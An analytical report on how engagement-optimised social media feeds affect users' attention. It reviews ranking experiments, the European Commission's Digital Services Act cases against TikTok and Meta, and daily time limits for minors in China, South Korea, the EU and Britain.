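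Suppose a user continues after each item with a probability of 0.5. The average session is then 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 items. If the platform finds more tempting items and the probability rises to 0.9, the average becomes 10. Suppose also that each item gives the user 1 unit of value but takes time worth 1.5 units. The user loses half a unit on every item, so the average session loses them 1 unit on the first feed and 5 on the second. A platform that measured session length would conclude that the second feed was five times as good.

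A user who foresaw such a loss would never open the app, so the full model gives people a reason to visit. Items have value for as long as the user's considered interest lasts. After that, impulse can keep them scrolling for nothing. Let q be the probability, after each item, that the interest continues, and p the probability that impulse carries the user on to another item once the interest has ended. An item is worth v while the interest lasts, and always costs W in lost time:

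items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table shows what happens to four feeds if v is 3 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Posts stay interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Posts are more tempting | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Posts are more tempting still | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

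Two of these feeds produce sessions of five items, but one is worth ten times as much to the user as the other. If the platform keeps making posts more tempting, sessions lengthen to six items and a visit is worth nothing to the user. If posts become any more tempting, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts abruptly. Real users may be slower to leave, since participants in the digital addiction experiment underestimated their own temptation by about a quarter. As in the simpler example, users could keep using a feed that leaves them worse off.

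In the model, the platform aims only to benefit its users but still goes wrong because it learns from behaviour alone. A browser add-on that re-ranked posts on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it had only clicks to learn from. Changing a company's incentives would therefore not be enough without other evidence of what users want.

The model also does not support a general ban on engagement signals. If few items are tempting in this way and all are about equally valuable, ranking by engagement comes close to the best possible result. More tempting items can also be more valuable, as when a video is both funny and worth watching. But engagement can mislead even when people are not acting on impulse, because a long series of instructional videos holds them longer than one short video that would have answered their question. Experiments on real feeds are needed to find out which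 of these cases applies.

### What Twitter users thought of their tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with its users' judgements in February 2023, shortly before the company became X. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each participant, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based timeline would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, describing the author's emotions and their own for each one and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

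The table shows how the engagement-based timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author is hostile to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

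Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, so the audit doesn't show that they would be better off with the newest tweets first. But the political tweets it chose were angrier, and people wanted those less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based timeline kept people on the site longer, so the extra use came with only a small improvement in how much they valued the tweets.

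In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They took the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, happier and less partisan than those in the engagement-based timeline.

But the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who get the feed they ask for may therefore see fewer opposing views. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. However, that fix adds a designer's goal to the user's own, and someone has to decide which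 goals to add.

The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them already selected for engagement, whereas a platform could choose from far more. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

The larger limitation for attention is that nobody used the simulated feed, so its effect on time spent or concentration is unknown. People also rated tweets one at a time, but someone may be glad to see each of 60 tweets and still wish they had stopped after 20. In the model's terms, such ratings measure the value of an item but provide little information about the pull to see another. A feed of better-liked posts could even make sessions longer.

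### Putting the newest posts first

A platform can also stop predicting engagement and show posts in chronological order. Guess and colleagues (2023) tested this on Facebook and Instagram in cooperation with Meta. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the lead author's policy school, the experiment ran from October to December 2020 and included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. The researchers randomly gave some users a chronological feed and left the others with the default.

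According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, people with the default feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. This implies that the chronological feed reduced daily use by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). The participants were evidently heavy users, so the effect on lighter users may differ.

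Some of that time went to competitors. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, or 2.2 and 5.6 extra hours over the study. That is about five minutes a day in total, on services that also rank by engagement. A limit on one company's ranking would therefore lose part of its effect, which is a reason to apply it to all the large platforms at once.

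UT Austin reports that the chronological feed also contained more political and untrustworthy content, but less uncivil content. Sorting by date avoids ranking posts by predicted engagement, but it ignores what users say they want and favours accounts that post often.

A later experiment on X suggests that turning off a feed algorithm may not undo its effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three-quarters had started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers measured engagement mainly by asking participants about their use of X.

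Among existing users of the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among existing users of the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Neither change significantly affected well-being.

Gauthier and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in political views. They explain this by noting that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off, so their chronological feed still reflects the algorithm's earlier choices. This could explain the engagement results too, although people who had already chosen the chronological feed probably differ from those who kept the default. If the explanation is right, a chronological option would do more for people opening a new account than for people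 who have used the algorithm for years.

### Ranking for social goals

Researchers have also replaced the ranking objective on live platforms without the companies' help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 participants to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, all of which used language models to classify posts.

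Two of the alternatives moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted average supporters of both parties would find valuable, and the fifth added news from 95 outlets. Researchers chose these goals, mostly to reduce political hostility, and nobody asked the participants what they wanted from their feeds. The experiment is still useful here because it tests how engagement changes when a platform ranks for something other than engagement.

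| Outcome, all five alternatives combined | Effect |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Hostility between parties (index) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of experiences on social media (index) | −0.038 standard deviations |

The increase on X is surprising if X's own ranking already maximises time spent there. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't necessarily face a strict choice between what is good for society and what is good for business. However, the changes were 12 to 22 seconds a day, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use is on phones. The feed that favoured posts with appeal to both parties reduced time on X, so the direction of the change also depended on the objective.

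The study did not measure unwanted use or concentration, and it found no effect on well-being. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes, perhaps because these replaced posts people valued with posts from unfamiliar accounts. The feed that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down reduced hostility between parties by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening people's experiences.

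An earlier experiment on X had a similar political aim. Researchers changed how much partisan hostility 1,256 users saw during the 2024 campaign, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Negative feelings towards the other party fell when people saw less hostility and rose when they saw more. Stray and colleagues put the reduction at about 2 points on a 100-point scale after ten days, compared with 1.5 points in their own experiment. Ranking can therefore change political attitudes a little, but an objective chosen to do that differs from one chosen to reduce unwanted use.

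### What could replace clicks

Satisfaction surveys are the most direct alternative, but they give platforms very few answers. A person who watches 100 clips a day and answers one question a week supplies 700 viewing times for every answer. Platforms predict everyone else's answers, but these predictions are a weak substitute, and if they are based mainly on clicks and viewing time, the ranking still depends heavily on engagement.

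Surveys also become easier to game once they determine what people see. Creators would have a reason to ask viewers for good ratings, as many already ask for likes. A company could ask about a clip straight after it ends and never ask about the whole evening. It could even meet a target for regretted time by driving away the users who regret the most, because people who have left a platform no longer regret any time on it.

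Long-term value is a second candidate. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people may keep scrolling on impulse, but they use considered judgement to decide whether to open the app. A platform could therefore learn more about people's considered preferences from whether they come back than from how long they stay. Milli and colleagues describe a "System 2 recommender", developed by Agarwal and others in 2024, which estimates these preferences from the timing of return visits.

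Return visits are plentiful and can be measured without a survey, but they are a doubtful guide to what people want because habit and notifications also bring people back. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok kept opening it because their friends were there. OpenAI defended its interest in return visits by describing them as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful, which shows how easily an engagement target can be mistaken for a measure of long-term value. Milli and colleagues describe another method that avoids some of this problem by counting passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want, though it still needs enough of users' answers to learn from.

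Users can also give explicit instructions, such as pressing "not interested", but on TikTok this seems to work only briefly. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* ("For You" pages) describes an audit in which feedback changed the feed for a while, but the feed drifted back unless the user kept repeating it. A law that required such a button would achieve little unless it also required platforms to keep following the instruction.

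Language models could let users give more detailed instructions. A user could ask for woodworking and local news, with no celebrity gossip and nothing infuriating before work, and a model could check each post against the request. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, language models sorted live feeds by descriptions of this kind for months, although researchers, rather than users, wrote the descriptions. In the Twitter audit, GPT-4 also rated the tweets from their text, and its ratings led to broadly the same conclusions as the readers' ratings.

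A feed that follows users' instructions would still leave two problems. Most people never change their settings, so the platform would need another objective for users who gave no instructions. And a request for better woodworking videos doesn't limit how much the feed shows, so a feed that met it perfectly could keep someone up later than before, unless they had also asked it to stop at 11 p.m.

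Surveys may be more useful for checking a ranking than for producing one, because a check needs only a sample of users rather than a prediction for every post. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing people's satisfaction after short and long sessions. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. They also suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing their answers with the time logged. The European Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, and regulators could apply the same checks to whatever replaces it.

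## The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission wants TikTok's "For You" feed to stop relying on viewing time because it has provisionally found that the feed draws some people into long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. It announced this finding on 6 November 2026, nine months after provisionally finding that infinite scroll and other features encourage compulsive use. Both findings rest on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which does not ban infinite scroll or set rules on viewing time. The Commission is trying to derive these limits from the act's general duty to reduce risk.

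### A duty to assess and reduce risk

The DSA places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services and to consider how their recommender systems affect those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The risks include serious harm to users' well-being and negative effects on minors. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

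Each company writes its own assessment, and the Commission judges it. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings, demand internal documents and send the company preliminary findings, which resemble charges. The company may then read the evidence and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The case can end with binding commitments from the company, or with a decision against it and a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

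Under this approach, the Commission has to show only that TikTok assessed a risk poorly or did too little about it, not that TikTok made any particular person ill. The Commission can also act on a new feature without waiting for legislators to name it. But the DSA sets no maximum session length or required stopping point, so a company may not know whether its safeguards are good enough until the Commission rejects them.

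### The rewards programme in TikTok Lite

The Commission's quickest success concerned TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app. In April 2024 TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that gave Lite users points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission objected that TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment before the launch. TikTok suspended the programme within days and later committed to withdraw it permanently from the EU. The Commission made that commitment binding in August.

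The case took under four months because the alleged breach was easy to establish. Mbioh (2026) points out in *Social media addiction and the Digital Services Act* that the Commission never ruled that paying people to watch videos was unlawful in itself. In Mbioh's view, another company could run a similar scheme if it first assessed the risks and added safeguards such as a cap on rewards.

The effects of a reward scheme are also easier to isolate than those of infinite scroll. The scheme has a launch date, and the company can count what users do to earn points. Infinite scroll has been part of the main app for years, and its effects are mixed up with those of autoplay and personalised ranking.

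### Infinite scroll and "autopilot mode"

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argues these features constantly reward users with new content, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". It says research links this state to compulsive behaviour and weaker self-control.

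According to the Commission, TikTok ignored important signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, including how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it. Although neither measure shows whether people wanted to stop, both are more informative than total hours of use. A 14-year-old who watches videos at 2 a.m. is probably losing sleep, and counting how often people open the app would identify those who make many brief visits.

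The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards ineffective, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, which add little friction, and parental controls demand time and skill from parents. The digital addiction experiment offers some support for the point about friction, because it reduced use with limits that most participants could not quickly extend.

The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of the app, for example by modifying its recommender system, disabling infinite scroll "over time", and introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night. "Over time" could mean stopping the feed after a certain amount of scrolling or phasing out infinite scroll altogether.

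In a statement to Stokel-Walker for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

The Commission based its views on TikTok's risk reports and internal data, the company's answers to its questions, a review of research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. The figures it gave the public were weaker evidence. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said at the *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026) that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on TikTok, and that 13- to 18-year-olds used it after midnight more than any other platform. These figures measure only when and how long young people use the app. Regnier also said that most of TikTok's 170 million EU users were children, which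 can't be right, because the EU has only about 80 million people under 18, less than half that number.

The February findings come closest to unwanted use among the three kinds of attentional harm. Compulsive use usually means use that people struggle to stop, but the Commission's public summary doesn't estimate how much of their time on TikTok people would rather cut. Push notifications could also interrupt people, though the Commission treats them as a cause of compulsive use. The Commission offers no evidence of a lasting loss of concentration.

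### The November findings on the "For You" feed

The November findings go further because they concern how TikTok chooses videos. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports a briefing in which officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender system of a major social media platform, and that they knew of no regulator elsewhere that had done so. One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

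According to the Commission, a "rabbit hole" begins when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos on a theme such as weight loss. The system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more of the same, and if the person keeps watching, it treats that as further evidence. Officials chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They think one such video may be harmless but that watching hundreds in succession is damaging, especially for young or vulnerable people.

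The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess this risk properly and failing to reduce it. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", a set of models meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. Users can also refresh the feed or press "not interested". The Commission found that dispersion does not reduce repetition enough, that refreshing helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while.

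Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation for the weak button, which is that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's request to see less of something. Suppose a hypothetical feed gives each video one point per second of predicted viewing and deducts ten points if the user has marked its theme "not interested". If the user has marked weight loss, a weight-loss video likely to hold them for 40 seconds scores 30 and still ranks above a cooking video likely to hold them for 25.

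The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. The company says it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see.

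### TikTok's own risk assessment

TikTok had already acknowledged part of the problem in its 2025 risk report, which Isola analyses. The company said that personalised recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when each video follows the rules. It calls such material "Concentrated Content" and rated the risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

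Isola shows why the lower rating is hard to check. TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category that also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. To support the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so removals don't show whether someone is still getting repeated videos on the same theme. TikTok also reported how many people used its controls, which does not show whether the controls changed their feeds.

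TikTok may have better evidence. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin recounts, an internal review found that TikTok had made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Withholding a safety feature from teenagers to make a comparison is hard to defend. But if TikTok chose the group at random, its data could show how much the changes reduced repetition and whether they affected how long people watched.

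The DSA lets the Commission demand this data, which is one of the main strengths of a risk duty. A law that only required an off switch would give a regulator less reason to ask whether a company's safeguards worked.

### Whether the evidence shows harm to attention

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes only harm to users' mental health. Officials told reporters that the case concerned the recommendation system, not notifications or endless scrolling. The Commission is therefore demanding a change to the ranking objective that would limit optimisation for attention, but its aim is to prevent harm to mental health rather than to attention.

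Preventing repeated exposure to harmful content would not necessarily prevent excessive use, or vice versa. If TikTok broke up a run of weight-loss content with videos about football and cooking, a user might still scroll until 2 a.m. Ranking videos by users' explicit preferences could give people more control without protecting their health, because a teenager might ask for extreme diet videos.

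The evidence for harm to mental health also has a gap. Investigators obtained internal documents and studied some 20,000 videos, with advice from psychiatrists, psychologists and system-design specialists. Analysing videos can establish how often the feed repeats a theme, but not how the repetition affects viewers. Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the Commission's findings closely match two Amnesty International studies, which documented how children who engaged with mental health videos could end up being shown a stream of depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty also collected accounts from young people and bereaved parents. These accounts make serious harm to some users plausible, but they can't show how common it is or how much of it the feed caused.

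Outsiders can't repeat the Commission's tests because officials keep the methods secret, which they said was to prevent platforms from gaming them. The officials also said they had spent two and a half years developing their investigative tools and had not needed the exact algorithm. TikTok can examine the evidence in the file, but independent researchers have to take the results largely on trust.

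TikTok could argue that disabling viewing time as a recommendation signal is disproportionate, since a stricter cap on videos about weight loss or sadness would address the stated harm without changing the rest of the feed. But it is hard to decide which videos to cap, because a recipe video may be useful to one viewer and part of a harmful sequence for another. Changing the signal for all videos could therefore be more practical than maintaining a list of themes.

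Dropping viewing time as a ranking signal might also reduce unwanted use, because pausing impulsively on a video would no longer lead the system to recommend more like it. The size of the effect is unknown, since none of the ranking experiments described earlier tested a short-video feed without viewing time. The Commission would have to define viewing time carefully. If TikTok stopped counting seconds but still recorded which videos people watched to the end, it would have much the same information. It could also give more weight to likes and shares, which are more deliberate than lingering but are still forms of engagement.

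### What the Act means by addiction

Another legal difficulty with the February findings is that the DSA doesn't define addiction and mentions it only in recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts interpret a law. The recitals refer to interfaces that may "cause" addictive behaviour or "stimulate" behavioural addictions.

Mbioh argues that this wording assumes too simple a chain, in which a particular feature triggers addictive behaviour, which then causes serious harm. Research on platform addiction also covers brain processes, existing mental health problems, social circumstances, conditioning by rewards and machine learning systems that adapt to each user. If these factors interact, a regulator looking for the effect of one feature may find little, even where the combination does considerable damage.

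The DSA also sets a high threshold for harm to well-being in general. It refers to "serious negative consequences", which in Mbioh's view excludes much of what people complain about, such as scrolling that disrupts sleep or checking notifications to relieve anxiety. The threshold for minors is lower, requiring only an actual or foreseeable negative effect. This gives the Commission a legal reason to emphasise children, even though adults use the same feed.

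Mbioh suggests that the legal test could instead be whether a design foreseeably contributes to harm, taking into account patterns across groups of users and combinations of features. Like CFG's proposal on cognitive integrity, this would work better for gradual harms but could also cover designs that do little damage.

Mbioh expected the Commission, based on its earlier practice, to focus on schemes like TikTok Lite, whose effects are large and easy to attribute, and to leave features such as infinite scroll mostly to user settings. In its February findings, the Commission instead considered four features together, rejected the user settings as inadequate and asked for a new basic design. But Mbioh also argues that regulating compulsive use in general would go against what the drafters intended, an argument TikTok could use if the case reaches court.

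### Meta and Snapchat

On 10 July 2026 the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026), Meta overlooked information about minors' use at night and failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission also found that teenagers could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, even those on by default.

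The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Four months later, it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would leave such features on by default for adults. These positions are in tension, but one possible defence is that the Digital Services Act's stricter duties apply only to very large platforms, while the newer proposal would also cover much smaller companies.

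Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable and their significance mainly strategic and symbolic. Even a contested case can influence companies that want to avoid a fine, but it leaves them uncertain about what the law requires.

The Commission is also still investigating whether the recommender systems of Facebook and Instagram create rabbit holes. A similar decision in that case would matter for TikTok, because a rule that applied only to TikTok could send people to Instagram Reels. When some Facebook and Instagram users lost their engagement-based feeds in 2020, they spent more time on rival apps.

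The Snapchat case is less relevant to attention because the Commission did not present addictive design as a main concern. In *Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules* (2026), the Commission announced proceedings over possible exposure of minors to grooming, recruitment for crime and information about the sale of drugs, vapes and alcohol.

### No final decision on design

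By mid-November 2026 the Commission had issued no final decision and accepted no commitments on TikTok's addictive design or its feed. It had opened the main investigation on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online, and split it into several parts. The table also includes TikTok Lite, which was a separate case.

| Subject | Latest step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | Binding commitments | August 2024 |
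| Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings | October 2025 |
| Advertising transparency | Binding commitments | December 2025 |
| Addictive design | Preliminary findings | February 2026 |
| Safety of minors' accounts | Preliminary findings | July 2026 |
| "For You" feed | Preliminary findings | November 2026 |

The Commission could fine TikTok over its feed in 2027 unless the company resolves the problem, according to *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. If the Commission based the fine on the whole group's turnover, 6% would be about $11 billion. A fine that large would matter even to ByteDance, but TikTok can keep its present design while the case continues, and it would probably challenge a decision in court.

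A decision against TikTok would bind only TikTok, although Isola notes that the same duties apply to other very large platforms with similar feeds. Dittmer wants binding rules for the whole industry. The proposed KIDS Act contains one such rule, which would forbid platforms to recommend content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired it. The rule's effect would depend heavily on how courts read "solely", because a platform might comply by giving user surveys a token weight in its ranking formula.

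## Daily time limits for minors in China, South Korea and the European Union

A regulator can enforce a daily time limit knowing only how old users are and how long they have been online, without examining a ranking formula or deciding which features are addictive. China has limited children's online gaming this way since 2019, and the European Commission has proposed an hour a day on social media and video apps for younger children. There is little evidence that such limits reduce use, partly because children can get round them and partly because the best data do not separate children from adults.

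### China's limits on online games

From November 2019, online game companies in China had to limit players under 18 to 1.5 hours a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and lock them out between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021, the government restricted minors to playing from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. This cut the maximum in a week without holidays from 10.5 hours to 3.

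The Chinese government made each company responsible for verifying its players' identities, recording their ages and cutting off minors. Tencent, one of the largest, reported that it complied. Thousands of small studios had far fewer resources for identity checks, and the authorities would have struggled to police them all.

### What the play records show

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the 2019 rule with records from Unity Technologies, whose software many developers use to build games and track how long people play. The records covered 7 billion hours of play in China, from 11 weeks before the rule took effect to 11 weeks after. The researchers classed a week's play as heavy if someone played for more than four hours a day on six days. Prompted by reviewers, they later made the same comparison for the 2021 rule.

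| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 rule: share of weekly play that was heavy | 0.77% | 0.88% |
| 2019 rule: average weekly play | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| 2021 rule: share of weekly play that was heavy | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| 2021 rule: average weekly play | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Play increased slightly both times, but Zendle and colleagues do not conclude that the rules backfired. Around the time of the 2019 rule, heavy play rose more in Belgium, Poland and Sweden than in China, and the change in China did not differ significantly from changes elsewhere in East Asia.

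The researchers also followed 10,000 player profiles that were active in all 22 weeks, including any that appeared to move abroad after the rule took effect. Players can appear to have moved by using a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location. Heavy play did not decline among these profiles either.

The study's main weakness is that Unity's records don't include players' ages. Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its Chinese games in September 2020. If the share was similar in Unity's games and the 2019 rule halved minors' play, total playing time would have fallen by about 3%. Average play rose by 7% over the same period, which could easily have hidden a fall of that size.

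The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a doubling of the odds of heavy play as practically important, which for a decrease is equivalent to a halving. If minors accounted for a similarly small share of heavy play, a rule that eliminated all of their heavy play would still have reduced the overall odds by far less than half. Tencent's figure dates from after the rule began, so minors may have accounted for a larger share beforehand. Even so, the results rule out a large fall in heavy play overall but not among children. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that the data lack players' ages, but they still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation.

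The analysis may also have missed some heavy players. The data contain about 2.4 billion profiles, more than the population of China, so many people must have had several. Someone who divided five hours a day among three games might not have counted as a heavy player in any of them.

Children could have evaded the rule by borrowing a relative's login, which would make an adult's account look busier. They could also have switched from large companies' games to small studios' games that did not check ages. Unity's data come mostly from small studios, so if children did switch, the rule could have reduced play on Tencent's games without any fall in the records. The researchers found no sign that children opened extra accounts, since new installations dropped from 127 million to 119 million a week.

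### South Korea's night-time ban

South Korea restricted when minors could play online games rather than for how long. From 2011 to 2021, its "Cinderella law" barred game companies from serving anyone under 16 between midnight and early morning. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of players' own reports suggesting that the restrictions did not reduce playing time.

However, total playing time is a poor measure of whether a night-time ban works. A 14-year-old who moved an hour of play from 1 a.m. to 5 p.m. would play just as much but could sleep an hour longer. The government dropped the ban in 2021, arguing that families should set their own limits and that young people had largely moved to mobile games, which the ban did not cover.

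### An hour a day in the KIDS Act

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would apply daily limits to social media and video apps, on top of its bans on features such as infinite scroll. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, sets out the age groups:

| Age | Permitted access | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3–12 | Child-friendly video services through a parent-controlled account, but no social media | 1 hour |
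| 13–14 | A "mini account" managed by a parent, with a limited number of contacts | 1 hour |
| 15–17 | The child's own account, without the banned features | None |

A one-hour daily limit would be a large cut for many children. The American children in the Karolinska study averaged two and a half hours a day on social media by age 13.

The size of the cut would depend on how the final law counts the hour. If each service applied its own limit, a 13-year-old with mini accounts on three apps could use them for three hours a day. A combined limit would prevent this, but companies would have to share information about each child's use, or the child's phone would have to keep count. A child with two phones could get around the phone's count. The age tiers also cover only social media and video-sharing services, so a child whose hour had run out could switch to a game.

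### Age checks and the burden of proof

A time limit for children works only if a service can identify which users are children. The think tank interface tested eight services popular with minors in the EU, including Instagram, Roblox, TikTok and YouTube, and found that all of them relied on the age users declared when they signed up.

The KIDS Act would require more. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that the act specifies when a company must verify a user's age and when it may use another method, such as estimating it. *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* (LaCasse) reports that companies could use the Commission's open-source verification tool, due by the end of 2026.

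Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schmon (2026) argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that age checks would undermine the privacy of all users, including adults. The industry group CCIA Europe warns that records linking children to their parents would attract cybercriminals. A tool that confirmed only that someone was over a certain age would reduce these risks, but it could not detect whether someone else used the phone afterwards. LaCasse reports that Australia's online safety regulator found teenagers getting round the country's social media ban for children relatively easily.

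The Commission would enforce the KIDS Act on the largest platforms with its existing powers under the Digital Services Act, while national regulators would handle most smaller services. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. LaCasse reports that investigations would have to finish within 90 days, whereas the Commission's main TikTok case has already lasted more than two and a half years.

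Commission President Ursula von der Leyen describes the proposal as "reversing the burden of proof". Large platforms would have to show that their services are safe for minors, whereas in the TikTok case the Commission has to prove a failing. The platforms would submit compliance plans and have an independent auditor examine new products, and the Commission could order changes based on the auditor's report.

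This reversal would matter more for rules on design than for time limits. An auditor can easily check whether a child's account stops working after an hour, but it is much harder to find out how many 12-year-olds are using an adult's account. The reversed burden would help with the second problem only if companies had to show how often their age checks failed, not merely that they had installed them.

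### The British household trial

The British government tested time limits in family homes before deciding on its own rules. Its announcement, *Children and parents to pilot social media bans*, described a six-week trial with 300 teenagers, one group of whom would be limited to an hour a day on the most popular apps. The trial that followed was shorter and had a much stricter limit. It lasted for the month of May and involved 309 households with a child aged 13 to 17, according to *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) by the research company Savanta, which interviewed teenagers and parents before and after.

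Parents in one group set a limit of 15 minutes a day for each app. Another group blocked the apps from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., a third deleted them, and a fourth changed nothing. The restrictions covered Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit, but not WhatsApp or YouTube.

| Restriction | Kept to it fully | Mostly kept to it | Did not keep to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per app | 32 | 28 | 15 |
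| Overnight curfew | 53 | 23 | 5 |
| Apps deleted | 51 | 19 | 3 |

Savanta placed families in the group they felt most comfortable with, so the differences between groups may partly reflect which families chose each one. But even among families willing to try the 15-minute limit, fewer than half kept to it fully. Some mistakenly applied a stricter limit of 15 minutes for all the apps together.

Teenagers under the curfew reported better sleep most consistently, while some of the clearest reports of better focus came from those who deleted the apps. These accounts are weak evidence about attention, because Savanta did not test concentration or record phone use. Many of the teenagers were also revising for exams, which could have made them study harder even without a restriction.

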